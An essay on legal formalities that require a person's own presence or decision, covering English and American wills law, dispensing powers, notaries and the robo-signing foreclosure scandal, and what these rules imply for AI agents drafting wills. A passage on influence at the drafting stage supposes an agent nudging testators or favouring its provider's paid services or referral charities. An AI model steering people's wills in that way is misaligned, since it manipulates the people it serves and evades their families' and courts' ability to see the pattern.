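# Legal formalities that require a human in person, and what they imply for AI agents

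## What legal formalities are and the reasons given for them

A legal formality is a required way of doing a legal act, such as putting it in writing, signing it or having it witnessed. Without it, the act fails or is weakened. Most dealings under American and English law require very few formalities and can be delegated to another person or to software. A company can let a program order a shipload of steel, and the contract binds the company even if no human looked at the order. The program could also draft a will for the company's owner, but as a rule the document has no effect until the owner adopts it as a will, in most places before two witnesses.

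The program in this example may be an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with little or no direction along the way. An agent told to restock a workshop can search suppliers' sites, compare prices, ask a seller about delivery, fill in the order form, pay from an account the user has linked and file the invoice. It may hand parts of the job to other agents, and the user may see nothing until the goods arrive. Agents also write and test software, book travel, answer customers and prepare contracts and official forms. Lawyers use the word "agent" differently, for someone with authority to change another's legal position, and software that is an agent in the computing sense may or may not be able to hold that role. The principal is the person for whom another person or a piece of software acts. Attribution is the legal rule that treats such an act as the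 principal's own, which is why the steel order binds the company. Many formalities limit attribution or attach conditions to it.

### When a formality is missing

According to *Two Forms of Formalism in Contract Law*, formalities change people's legal positions by their form alone, so a court has nothing to interpret. Kennedy (2000) explains in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* that a person who omits the form gets nothing, however clear their intention. But in practice, omitting the form can have several results, of which nullity is the most severe.

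An act is void when it has no legal effect. *Gifts, Bargains, and Form* (Baron, 1989) gives two standard examples: a formal will that nobody witnessed, and a gift that the giver never handed over, which remains the giver's property. A voidable act is valid until someone with the right to cancel it does so. Under the American Truth in Lending Act, a borrower who puts up an existing home as security generally has three business days to cancel the loan. If the lender never gives the required notice of that right, the loan is still valid, but the borrower may cancel it for up to three years.

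An unenforceable contract exists, but a court will not make the parties keep it. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly all American states have enacted for sales of goods, requires a signed writing for sales of $500 or more, though an electronic record will usually do. Murphy (2019), in *The Formality of Contractual Obligation*, points out that this rule makes some real and well-considered bargains unenforceable. Saylor Academy's *The Formalities of a Contract* notes that contracts that by their own terms cannot be completed within a year commonly need a signed writing too.

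Sometimes a missing formality only makes the act harder to prove. In a 1930 case reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Bargain or Gift?*, a federal court in New York considered a bankrupt man's promise, in a document under seal, to pay a former lover $1,000 a month. A hundred years earlier, the seal would have been enough for her to win. By 1930, New York law treated it only as presumptive evidence that the man had received something in return, and the court found the presumption rebutted. A claimant with no seal would have had to prove the exchange without that presumption.

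### Three things presence can mean

When people say that someone must do a legal act "in person", they may mean any of three requirements. Personal decision means the person must make the choice, whoever carries it out. Personal performance means the person must personally carry out the act, such as signing. Personal appearance means the person must be before a witness or official, either in the room or, where the law allows it, by live video.

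Under the English Wills Act 1837, the testator (the person whose will it is) must decide to make the will and be present when it is signed, but need not sign it personally. Section 9, which Curley (2017) sets out in *Will-Making Formalities*, lets somebody else sign in the testator's presence and at the testator's direction. The testator must also make or acknowledge the signature before two witnesses who are present at the same time. The substitute signer could even be the sole beneficiary, which the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, found odd in 2017 because a witness cannot benefit. By contrast, nobody can swear an oath of office on the office-holder's behalf.

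The seven cases below are wills; notaries; the presidential autopen (a machine that reproduces a signature); powers of attorney; marriage, voting and oaths; contracts made by software; and waiting periods. They differ in which of these requirements the law imposes. When the law requires only a personal decision, a machine can do much of the work of carrying it out, but it can do almost none when the law requires personal performance.

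### The classic accounts

Two articles from 1941 still frame the subject. Lon Fuller's "Consideration and Form" covers contracts, and Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson's "Classification of Gratuitous Transfers" covers mainly wills. They reached overlapping conclusions, although neither cites the other, as Hirsch (2014) observes in *Formalizing Gratuitous and Contractual Transfers*.

Fuller was writing about consideration, the rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in exchange for it. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, he separated two sorts of objection to enforcing a bare promise. The first, an objection to substance, is that promises of gifts are not important enough to occupy the courts. The second, an objection to the manner of promising, is that witnesses may lie about these promises and people make them on impulse.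 A ceremony can fix problems with the manner of promising. A formality in this sense therefore leaves people free to do the act, as long as they do it in the required way.

Fuller gave formalities three functions. The evidentiary function is to leave reliable proof that the act was done, by whom and in what terms. It requires the person to leave a trace that will outlast memory. According to Hirsch, this matters more when the parties won't be around to testify, when a long time will pass before anyone asks, and when the terms are complicated. Wills usually meet at least two of these conditions, since the testator is dead by the time the question comes up, often decades after the will was made.

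The cautionary function of a formality is to make people stop and think before they are bound, while leaving the choice to them. The evidence that particular forms do this is mixed. Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment* describes an anonymous online experiment in which people made promises about dividing money and could then break them without legal penalty. Most kept their word whatever the formality. A written recital that something had been given in exchange made no significant difference, but handing over a small sum, between 25 cents and a dollar, did increase promise-keeping. The experiment measured how people behaved after promising, not how hard they thought beforehand, so it supports Fuller only indirectly. It does suggest that a formality people carry out influences them more than one that is only written down.

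Sealing a document once required hot wax and a physical object that stood for its owner. In most American states, a printed word or the initials "L.S." later sufficed, and few signers knew what these meant. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg argued in 1982, in an extract that CALI reprints, that the old rule making sealed promises binding had become untenable for this reason. By then, about two-thirds of the states had changed the rule by statute.

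Fuller's remaining function, channelling, is providing a standard form that shows everyone a legal act is intended. The person has to know which form produces which result, and choose it. Fuller compared this to speech. A speaker has to put wordless thought into conventional words, and someone planning a transaction has to fit a loose set of aims into a lease, a deed or a written contract. The form helps the parties as well as judges, because they can use it to show each other, without going to court, that negotiations are over and they have a deal.

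Fuller did not think every transaction needed a legal formality. A situation may already make people careful, leave good evidence, or clearly mark the point at which talk becomes commitment, and then a legal form adds only a burden. Fuller called this natural formality. It also helps explain why giving up a right usually takes less ceremony than creating one. Tearing up a will looks final to anyone who sees it, but a written statement of who should get the house could be a will or just a note for a meeting with a lawyer.

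Gulliver and Tilson wrote that formalities serve ritual, evidentiary and protective functions. The ritual function is to separate a person's final decision, through a ceremony, from the loose things people say and write about what will happen to their property. The protective function is to guard the person against fraud, pressure and incapacity at the moment of acting, by requiring them to act in front of others, ideally people with nothing to gain. They thought this protection mattered only for the dying, whose judgment and resistance might be weak, because anyone else who had given in to pressure could later challenge the transfer or, with a will, revoke it.

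Scholars disagree about how to classify the ritual function. Hirsch equates it with Fuller's channelling function, while *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) treats "cautionary" and "ritual" as two names for one function. I think the difference matters, if only because a ceremony can persuade a judge that someone intended an act even if it did not make that person think about it.

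A person can sign a stack of papers wherever the lawyer has stuck a yellow tab, and so leave a clear record of intent, without reading any of them.

John Langbein's 1975 article "Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act" combined the lists into the version that most lawyers now learn: evidentiary, channelling, cautionary and protective. The commentary to the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a model statute for American states, adopts the same four, according to willstrustsestates.info's *The Four Functions of Will Formalities*. Langbein, who wanted courts to forgive harmless mistakes in wills, used "channelling" for an effect Fuller had not stressed: compliance produces "considerable uniformity in the organization, language, and content of most wills". Hirsch explains that a witness requirement could affect wording because people know that rules for wills exist but not how to satisfy them,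 so they go to a lawyer, who writes a standard document. The client pays more at the start, but the courts spend less time later working out what the client meant.

These accounts explain why forms are useful better than they explain why the law should require them. Eric Posner, whose 1996 critique Hirsch discusses, argued that parties who want good evidence or a clear signal can arrange it for themselves. Posner thought the only solid reason to require forms was to stop people from inventing agreements, and that the best formality would be an act "cheap for a promisor to engage in but costly for a wrongdoer to mimic". Hirsch answers that many people, especially those making gifts and wills, do not know enough to choose well. Hirsch also argues that parties cannot just declare their words final, because without some settled form the declaration is as open to doubt as the words. This second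 answer seems right for wills, but it has less force in trades where a handshake is already enough.

The writing, signature and witness rules for wills go back to statutes of 1540 and 1677, and Baron finds little sign that the lawmakers were thinking mainly of the functions now attributed to the rules. The rules could still serve those functions today, but their age is weak evidence that they do.

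### Friction, and acts that only the person can do

Friction is the time, effort or expense that a procedure imposes, whether or not anyone intended it. Fuller treated it as a drawback that should be kept in proportion to the importance of the transaction. Mark Glover argued in 2009 that friction is part of the purpose of will formalities, because tedious formalities discourage people from making wills, and more property then passes by default to spouses and blood relatives. Hirsch rejects this, pointing out that courts say they favour the freedom to make a will and that recent reforms have reduced formalities.

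Hirsch is more persuasive about the purpose of formalities, but the reply does not disprove that they limit how often people perform legal acts. Hirsch relies on that effect when objecting that formalities deter poorer people from making wills. A procedure that takes an afternoon limits how often anyone will go through it, and a person can stand before only one pair of witnesses at a time. The classic lists of reasons for formalities concern whether a single act was genuine and considered, and barely cover how many such acts there will be.

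They also explain little about acts that count only because a particular person did them. Emens (2025) studies documents that people call contracts, and often sign, without any thought of going to court. These include contracts that people make with themselves and agreements in which a psychiatric patient states an intention not to self-harm and sets out what to do in a crisis. Nobody expects a judge to enforce them, so any value they have must come from something else, and it is hard to see what value would remain if an assistant signed for the patient. A psychiatrist whom Emens cites called the patient agreements a dangerous myth, so their value is disputed, and the documents are better evidence of what people expect from signing than of what signing achieves.

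The philosopher Morris Cohen argued more broadly, in a 1933 essay excerpted by Open Casebook, that handshakes, signatures and oaths of office provide evidence but also meet a human need for ceremony, which draws clear lines where people would otherwise see blurred ones. The law recognises something of this kind in the non-delegable act, which has no legal effect if someone else does it for the person, even if the substitute follows every instruction and leaves flawless evidence.

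### Honest intentions and good advice

An old complaint against formalities is that they harm the people they are supposed to help. In 1757 the English judge Lord Mansfield considered a 1677 statute that required at least three witnesses for a will of land. He thought the honest wills overturned for defects of form far outnumbered the fraudulent wills that the formalities had prevented. Curley describes a 1997 Canadian case in which a woman's name stood at the top of her will but not at the end, and she had neither signed nor acknowledged it before two witnesses. The British Columbia Court of Appeal held the will invalid and said that it had no power to do otherwise. The province has since given its courts that power.

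Nobody knows how common such failures are. Baron cites a study of will contests in which formal defects rarely invalidated a will, but few wills are contested. Disappointed relatives may not know that they have a case, or may not bring one because they think the will is fair. Court records also don't show how many people never made a will because the procedure put them off.

Formalities also burden some people more than others. In the early 1840s Antillico Kirksey, a widow in Alabama, gave up her home and moved her children more than sixty miles because her brother-in-law had promised her a place to raise them. After two years he moved her to a poor house in the woods, and then made her leave that too. In an 1845 decision that CALI reprints, the state's supreme court overturned her $200 verdict because it considered the promise a mere gratuity. Yet a Maine court had written in 1839, in a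 case that Open Casebook quotes, that a cent or a peppercorn would count as consideration. A lawyer might have told her to bargain for the promise, or to get it under seal. Fuller admitted, in a passage that CALI also reprints, that only people who already know what a legal form does can use it safely. Similarly, Hirsch writes that people of modest means are more likely to be put off making a will by the formalities, and more likely to get them wrong if they try.

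## Wills: two witnesses in the room

These formalities most directly burden people who write their own wills. In England and Wales, a new will must satisfy section 9 of the Wills Act 1837, as reworded by Part IV of the Administration of Justice Act 1982. Parliament called the 1982 change a relaxation, but a will can still fail if one witness leaves the room too soon.

### A signing, step by step

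Suppose a retired teacher wants to leave a house to a niece. The will must be in writing, but section 9 has no rule about who composes or types it, so the words can come from the teacher, a solicitor, a friend or a program. The writing serves the evidentiary function by recording the terms.

The teacher signs next, and it must appear that the teacher meant the signature to give the will effect. The signature helps prove who made the document. It also marks the point at which a draft becomes a decision, so most of the cautionary function comes from this step. The Wills Act 1837 originally required the signature to be at the foot or end of the will. The current wording does not, so a name at the top can count if the teacher meant it to.

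Two neighbours must be present together when the teacher signs the will or acknowledges an earlier signature. This mainly protects the teacher from coercion. A nephew who wants to force the teacher to sign has to do it in front of two other people, or frighten the teacher beforehand into hiding the coercion. The neighbours can also later tell a court what happened.

Each neighbour then signs, or acknowledges a signature already made, in front of the teacher. The other neighbour need not be present for this. After the teacher's death, a court can use the neighbours' names to look for them. Section 9 requires witnesses to "attest" as well as sign but prescribes no form of words. Lawyers disagree about what attesting adds, and *Testing Times for Attestation* discusses the dispute. The formalities also serve the channelling function, because the finished paper looks like a will to anyone who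 finds it.

The neighbours do not have to read the will. They may be able to say that the teacher seemed well and signed willingly, but not that the teacher understood the clause about the house. If the will leaves something to either neighbour, or to either one's spouse or civil partner, that gift fails but the rest of the will stands.

### Why the law is strict about wills

The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) says wills should be treated differently from other documents, partly because the testator will be absent from any later hearing. People often make wills without professional help and involve nobody but the witnesses, so there is no other party who has a copy and remembers the negotiations. The Commission adds that fraud and forgery are not unusual in wills cases, and that the culprit is usually a relative, friend or carer. A court would often have to ask these same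 people what the testator wanted.

Courts presume that the deceased intended a properly executed will to be their will, as Brook (2019) notes in *To dispense or not to dispense?*, so the will's supporters need not prove that intention from scratch.

Courts have enforced the rules even when nobody doubted what the person wanted. *Curing Execution Errors and Mistaken Terms in Wills* gives a standard example, a will that failed because one witness went to the washroom before the other had finished signing. *Partial Harmless Error for Wills* (Horton, 2018) describes a 1945 California case in which a man signed at his desk in front of a friend, who added a signature and left. The man then asked his secretary, who had been working a few feet away, to sign as well. The court rejected the will on the ground that someone who is busy with other work and learns only afterwards what happened was not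 present at the signing.

California exempts wills from witnessing if the important parts are in the testator's own handwriting. In 1920 its supreme court refused a handwritten will because the testator had used a rubber stamp for the name of his country house. The court accepted that his intention was obvious but said it was irrelevant. Wendel (2017) argues in *Wills Act Compliance and the Harmless Error Approach* that the usual account exaggerates how strict courts were. He may well be right about the typical case, but families could not count on a lenient judge.

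### Who may sign and who must choose

The rule that lets "some other person" sign for the testator dates from 1837 and helps people who are paralysed, blind or very weak. That person performs only the physical act of signing.

The choice of what to leave to whom is much harder to delegate. English courts require the testator to know and approve the contents of the will. The Law Commission's draft Bill would turn this into a statutory requirement that the testator understood that they were making a will and understood its "content and broad effect". Soldiers on active service would still be exempt from the formalities, but not from this requirement.

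The draft Bill makes one allowance for people who lose capacity between giving instructions for a will and signing it. The will can be valid if they had capacity when they gave the instructions, the will carries those instructions out, and the instructions still reflect what they want. When they sign, they need to understand only that they gave instructions earlier and are now making a will. A lawyer may therefore put a client's decisions into a will that the client can no longer follow in detail, but the client must have made those decisions.

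A testator can also leave a fund to trustees and let them decide how to divide it, for example among the grandchildren. Lawyers call this a power of appointment. The testator's own will gives the trustees this power and sets its limits. Someone who holds a power of attorney over the testator's bank accounts and house cannot use it to make the testator's will.

The Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who cannot decide for themselves, can order a "statutory will" for an adult who lacks the capacity to make a will. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Someone authorised by the court signs the will in the person's name before two witnesses, and the court adds its seal. The will is therefore still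 witnessed even though the testator plays no part, but a judge, who can hear evidence and has nothing to inherit, decides what it says.

The Law Commission proposes lowering the minimum age for making a will from 18 to 16. The family court could also authorise a younger child who is competent to make a will to do so themselves, rather than making it for them.

### What South Australian judges forgave

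In 1974 a law reform committee in South Australia suggested, in a report on inheritance, that judges should be able to excuse technical failures in wills. The state's parliament agreed a year later. Its Supreme Court could now accept a document as a will, despite missing formalities, if there was no reasonable doubt that the dead person had intended it to be one. Commonwealth lawyers call this a dispensing power, and Americans call it the harmless error rule.

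Langbein (1987), in *Excusing Harmless Errors in the Execution of Wills*, examined how the court had used the power up to June 1986. According to Horton's account of the study, Langbein found no cases in the first three years and 41 after that. The judges readily forgave errors in witnessing. They accepted wills with one witness, with none, or with witnesses who had not been together. They also gave effect to many unsigned, unwitnessed handwritten changes to valid wills. Langbein thought these omissions easy to excuse because people assume that the original ceremony still covers the document.

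The judges had more difficulty with missing signatures. The first completely unsigned will they accepted, as Brook describes, came from a married couple who had each signed the other's will by mistake. In a later case, a wife's homemade will was left unsigned when she and her husband made their wills in front of neighbours. The court accepted that will too, though nobody asked it to accept a spoken one.

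Langbein concluded from the cases that writing was the hardest formality to excuse, followed by signature, and that the presence of witnesses was much easier to excuse than either. He thought this was because writing and signature had more value as evidence and as a caution to the signer.

The study supports ranking witnesses low, but less firmly than its 41 cases might suggest. South Australia did not let parties settle disputes over wills, so the court had to rule even when the family agreed, and only three of the cases were real contests. The cases show that judges can do without witnesses when nobody suspects foul play, but not how many relatives were deterred from pressuring a dying person because two outsiders would be in the room. Writing ranked highest because the statute applied only to a "document", not because of anything the judges decided.

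Once a signature is optional, a court has to decide whether someone had made up their mind. In one of Langbein's cases, a lawyer who thought he was having a heart attack wrote his wishes in a notebook. He recovered and never had the note witnessed, perhaps because he forgot it or had second thoughts. Baron (2016), in *Irresolute Testators, Clear and Convincing Wills Law*, points out that proof of an error must come from outside the signed document and after its maker has died, and formalities were supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. American reformers responded to this problem by requiring "clear and convincing" proof, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones.

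In 1994, South Australia loosened its law by removing the requirement that the person had intended the document to be their will. Under that version, a court accepted as a will the "Will Instruction Sheet" that a woman had filled in for her solicitor. She had died before she saw the draft. Parliament restored the requirement in 2000.

Queensland courts have reached results that are hard to predict. In 2017 one accepted as a will a text message that a man had typed shortly before his death and never sent. In an earlier case, the state's appeal court rejected a handwritten, unsigned document that a woman had revised many times, because the changes suggested she was still thinking. The dissenting judge thought the changes were minor and showed that she had kept adopting the document as her will.

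Legislators, especially in America, have feared a flood of such disputes. Stephanie Lester, a lawyer who re-examined South Australia's cases in 2007, found 32 decisions under the power in 2005 and 2006 alone. But by then a probate registrar could handle simple applications, so the rise does not mean there were 32 courtroom disputes. Horton studied 2,453 estates in Alameda County, California, from 2008 to 2010. California's new rule could have applied to 1,543 of them, and people invoked it five times. This is good evidence that the rule did not cause a flood of litigation in its first two years, at least in a version that still requires the testator to sign.

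Even then, a signature may not settle the matter. Gerard Caspary, a history professor at Berkeley, typed a one-page "Last Will" the day before meeting a lawyer. It left most of the estate to the Holocaust Museum in Washington and gave the executors "5% (?)". Caspary wrote a name and contact details at the foot, met the lawyer, and never replied to several messages about signing the formal version. After Caspary's death, a relative asked a court to accept the typed page. The case settled, and the museum received a share.

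### The 2025 proposals and the American model

The Law Commission drew on this experience when it proposed replacing the 1837 Act. Under its draft Bill, a will would still have to be in writing and signed, and two witnesses would still have to be present together and then attest. The Bill would also clarify that attesting means confirming that the testator signed or acknowledged the will in the required way, whether or not the witness knew the document was a will.

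The Commission recommended a dispensing power for England and Wales, which would let a court treat a document as a valid will if satisfied that it showed the person's testamentary intentions when it was made and that those intentions lasted until death. The court could consider electronic files and sound or video recordings. The Commission accepted that this would bring some uncertainty, but said that similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not caused a disproportionate rise in litigation.

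People who sign a will for the testator would lose any gift it makes to them, as witnesses already do. The same would apply to the signer's spouse, civil partner or live-in partner, and to a witness's live-in partner. A court could allow the gift if it thought this just and reasonable given the person's conduct.

For electronic wills, the testator, the witnesses and anyone signing for the testator could be present to one another by live video. The will would also need a "reliable system" that links each signature to its signatory, distinguishes the will from any copies, and protects the will against alteration or destruction by anyone except the testator or someone the testator has authorised. Paper wills would still require everyone to be physically present. A temporary amendment allowed video witnessing of paper wills during the pandemic, but it expired in January 2024.

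These conditions are stricter than the name "electronic wills" suggests. In *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, Patterson (2026) describes the three tasks as custody, identity and tamper control. Patterson notes the Commission's view that a home computer or personal cloud account would not be enough to prove which file is the will, and concludes that the infrastructure "has been specified, and does not yet exist". Even a secure file would not reveal someone standing behind the camera. The Society of Will Writers gives the example of a dishonest person coaching an elderly testator over a video call.

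The American counterpart, the Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019, takes effect only in states that enact it. It requires text that people can read, a signature and, ordinarily, two witnesses. Each state can decide whether the witnesses may be present electronically and whether a notary may replace them. The American model has no equivalent of the English proposal's reliable system, so its technical requirements are lighter. However, anyone who signs on the testator's behalf must be in the testator's physical presence, whereas under the English draft a friend in another city could sign for the teacher over video.

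None of the English proposals is law. In the Government response to the Law Commission report *Making a Will* in May 2025, justice minister Sarah Sackman welcomed the report and promised to consider it in detail. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) listed the wills project among those still awaiting a decision in February. Under an agreed protocol, the full response was due within a year of the Law Commission report's publication, so by November 2026 it was about six months late.

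A House of Lords committee complained about the delay in October. Rose (2026), in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, reported Sackman's reply of 25 November. Sackman wrote that electronic wills "could modernise the will-making process", that they would need safeguards for vulnerable people, and that the formal response would come as soon as possible. Until the law changes, paper is the only safe choice, because the Law Commission considers it unclear whether an electronic will could be valid under the 1837 Act.

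### What an AI agent could do

Section 9 does not stop an AI agent from drafting the teacher's will or advising on it. The agent could ask about the family, suggest a trust for a disabled nephew, warn that a gift to a witness would fail, and arrange a time for the neighbours to come round. The teacher would still have to understand and approve the will.

If the agent used the wrong words, a court might be able to correct them. Courts can already rectify a will that contains a clerical error or reflects a misunderstanding of the testator's instructions. The draft Bill would add a third ground, a failure to understand the meaning or direct effect of the language used, without specifying whose failure it must be. That wording could cover software, but a judge would have to decide whether a program can fail to understand something.

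The agent could also operate a machine that puts the teacher's signature on the page. If the teacher presses the button while both neighbours watch, the machine is a writing tool like a pen, and English courts have long accepted marks and stamps as signatures. A standing instruction to sign the will once the draft is ready would be much riskier. Section 9 allows a signature by the testator, or by another person in the testator's presence, and a program that signs overnight fits neither description well. The teacher could acknowledge the signature to two witnesses the next morning, but someone might later argue that there was no valid signature to acknowledge, so it would be safer to sign again.

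An agent almost certainly cannot sign as "some other person". In English statutes a person can be a human being or an organisation such as a company, and software is neither. The draft Bill would remove any doubt by requiring "another individual", which ordinarily means a human being. It also uses "individual" for witnesses, so an agent could not be one, though it could run the video call on which they appear.

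An agent with broad access to the teacher's accounts could make an electronic will harder to prove. If the agent holds the teacher's login and signing key, a record of the key's use does not show that the teacher used it. The agent might also be able to change the file, and a reliable system has to prevent any change that the testator has not authorised or directed. A provider could deal with both problems by keeping the signing key and the finished will where the agent cannot reach them.

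The proposed dispensing power might let a will drafted by an agent take effect without the usual formalities. Suppose the teacher tells an agent to leave the house to the niece, approves the draft on screen and dies before the neighbours arrive. A court could read the conversation and accept the draft, as Australian courts have accepted unsigned wills after hospital admissions and missed appointments with solicitors. If the agent had been updating the draft every few weeks as the teacher's views changed, the court would face the same difficulty that divided the Queensland judges. Most people have only a few versions of a will because drafting by hand is slow, but an agent could leave hundreds, and only a signature would show which one the teacher had settled on.

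### Influence at the drafting stage

Someone can influence a will long before the witnesses arrive. An agent might present equal shares for all nieces and nephews as the normal choice, and a tired client might accept it. A company that runs a will-writing service might have its agent recommend the company as a paid executor, or favour a charity that pays for referrals. The English rule against gifts to witnesses would not cover these arrangements. Even the proposed extension leaves out whoever drafted the will, and covers only the people who witness or sign it and their partners.

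The law of undue influence would invalidate few wills shaped by an AI agent's persuasion. It applies when pressure makes testators act against their own judgment, so successfully persuading them is lawful. To make undue influence easier to prove, the Law Commission proposes that a court could infer it from reasonable grounds for suspicion, unless the other side proved otherwise. But the proposed clause refers to influence by "a person" and directs the court to consider that person's conduct and relationship with the testator. It would cover a son who had told the agent to keep steering his mother towards favouring him in her will. If the agent had done this without human direction, the clause would not obviously apply to anyone, and a challenger would probably have to argue that the testator did not know and approve the will's contents.

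Human helpers cause the same trouble. *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a High Court case about a will that Mark Briant made in 2022, when he was 92, had Parkinson's disease and lived with his daughter. He told his solicitor that he wanted to leave half his estate to his wife, Rosemary. The solicitor suggested putting that half into a trust so that the local council could not take it to pay for her care. Rosemary would then receive only the income, unless the daughter agreed to let her have capital, and the daughter would inherit whatever was left.

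The solicitor did not read the will to Briant before he signed it. The signing met every formality, and nobody claimed that Briant lacked mental capacity. The judge still found that Briant had not known and approved the contents, because the solicitor had not explained the change clearly enough. Witnesses could not have caught the mistake, since they do not check whether the testator has understood the will.

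This is a good answer to anyone who would bar AI systems from drafting wills just because they can influence people. The requirement of knowledge and approval already covers bad advice from any source, and an agent that asked Briant to explain the trust in his own words might have done better than his solicitor did. An agent could also keep a complete transcript, if the provider preserved it until the client died. But a court can ask a solicitor why he suggested a change, and it could not question a program that the provider had since replaced. A popular drafting system with a slight bias toward one kind of gift could also shift thousands of wills in the same direction, whereas a solicitor's habits affect only his own clients. Each family would see only its own will, which would not reveal the pattern.

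## Notaries: appearing in person and by video

A notary does work similar to that of a witness to a will, but for deeds, mortgages, court papers and many other documents. Unlike a neighbour who witnesses a will, a notary holds a public office, so strangers can rely on the notary's certificate without knowing anyone involved. The United States has several million notaries. Most are not lawyers, and many notarise documents alongside another job, such as bank teller.

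### What an American notary certifies

Most notarial work consists of acknowledgments and sworn statements. In an acknowledgment, a person tells the notary that they signed a document for the purpose stated in it, though they may have signed it at home the week before. Under the Kansas Legislature's *Requirements for certain notarial acts* (2024), the notary must determine that the person is who they claim to be and that the signature is theirs. Some states are stricter. The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* keeps a general rule that the person must sign in front of the notary.

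In a sworn statement, such as an affidavit, a person swears or affirms to the notary that what the document says is true, and risks prosecution for perjury if it is not. The notary certifies that a particular person took the oath, but has no duty to check whether the statement is true.

Both acts require personal appearance. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model statute that about half the states have adopted in some form, explains that appearance lets the notary verify who the person is and judge whether they are competent and acting knowingly and willingly. Suppose a man brings his elderly father to a bank to sign over the father's house. The notary compares the father's face with his driving licence. If the father cannot say what the paper is for, or looks to his son before every answer, the notary may refuse to notarize it.

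This check is shallow because the notary has only a few minutes and usually does not read the deed. The father could know that he is giving away his house but not that he could have kept the right to live there. An American notary who is not a lawyer is not allowed to explain this to him, because the model statute bars notaries from giving legal advice or drafting legal documents.

Afterwards, there is often little evidence that the father appeared. The certificate is a few lines of standard wording with a signature and a stamp. The Uniform Law Commission let each state decide whether notaries must keep a journal of their work, because some people thought the requirement too burdensome. Without a journal, a court deciding whether the signer was in the room may have only the notary's word.

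### Notaries who advise

In most of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a state-appointed specialist lawyer, and advising the parties is part of the formality. A contract to sell a house in Germany is void unless a notary records it, although a completed transfer can make it valid. Under the German statute on notarial recording, the notary must find out what the buyer and seller want, explain the legal consequences, and clearly write down their agreement. The notary must also take care that an inexperienced party is not put at a disadvantage. The notary then reads the whole deed aloud, and the parties approve and sign it.

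This procedure would probably have helped the father with the house, and perhaps Mark Briant, whose solicitor never read his will to him. But it costs more, and nobody can make the parties listen to forty pages of clauses. Since 2022 Germany has let people found a private limited company by video call with a notary, but it did not extend this to sales of land.

Louisiana, whose private law descends partly from French and Spanish law, has something similar called the "authentic act", a document that the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. According to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report*, Louisiana's legislature has asked the state's law institute to study whether people should be able to execute these acts by video. A New York bill, still in committee in 2026, would move ordinary American practice slightly closer to the European model. It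 would require notaries to ask anyone transferring a home set questions to make sure they understand the transaction.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In roughly half of the American states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home generally has to go to court. If the borrower puts up no defence, the lender asks for judgment without a trial and proves the debt with an affidavit. The signer swears to have personal knowledge of the facts, which usually means having checked the lender's records. When foreclosures soared after 2007, mortgage servicers, which collect payments and pursue defaults for loan owners, had teams of employees sign affidavits in bulk by hand. This practice became known as robo-signing.

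Jeffrey Stephan led such a team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania. He testified that he signed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 documents a month. The higher figure is about one per minute of a working month. Borrowers' lawyers questioned him under oath in pretrial depositions, in a Florida case in December 2009 and a Maine case in June 2010.

The Maine case concerned the home of Nicolle Bradbury, who had fallen behind on her mortgage. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid programme, asked Stephan what he did with each affidavit. Stephan said he checked the figures, the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read the rest or look at the attached documents, though the affidavit vouched for them. He also did not sign in front of the notary, whose certificate stated that Stephan had appeared and sworn to the contents.

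The trial judge set aside the ruling that GMAC's side had won with the affidavit, found that it had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, and ordered it to pay Bradbury's costs. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC in 2006 over a false affidavit. Maine's supreme court, in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), called the practice reprehensible but upheld the judge's refusal to hold the lender in contempt.

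Employees of other lenders gave similar accounts. One at Bank of America said she signed up to 8,000 documents a month and typically did not read them. In September and October 2010, GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states, and the attorneys general of all fifty states opened a joint investigation.

At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, employees signed one another's names, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. Many people signed as "Linda Green", an employee whose name was short and easy to spell. The company's founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulent documents, and received a five-year prison sentence.

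In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers: Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally Financial (GMAC's parent). Oklahoma made its own agreement. About $20 billion was to go toward relief for borrowers, including at least $10 billion to reduce what they owed and $3 billion for refinancing. The servicers paid the other $5 billion in cash, of which $1.5 billion went to people who had lost homes to foreclosure between 2008 and 2011, or about $1,480 each. The settlement also covered other abuses, such as mishandled requests to modify loans, so the total does not measure the harm done by false affidavits.

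That harm is hard to estimate. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found widespread faults in affidavits and notarisation, but also that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. Only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or was legally protected as a member of the armed forces. But the examiners worked mainly from the servicers' own files, so they could have missed payments that a servicer had credited to the wrong account.

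### Why a human check failed

Stephan and the notaries were real people with authority to sign, and nobody impersonated Stephan or forced him to sign. The law required both a signer and a notary to handle the documents between the lender's computer system and the court, but for years neither did the job that the paperwork described.

The notaries often worked for the same company as the signers. A notary who insisted on an oath for each affidavit would have delayed the whole team and probably gained nothing. A false certificate also looks exactly like a true one. Judges had no reason to doubt a stamped affidavit in a case nobody was defending, and most borrowers could not afford a lawyer who would ask for a deposition.

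Proper notarisation would not have fixed the main problem, because appearing in person shows who is making a statement but does not make that person check the facts. Stephan could have stood before the notary, shown his licence and willingly sworn to an affidavit he had not read, and the notary could truthfully have certified his appearance, identity and oath.

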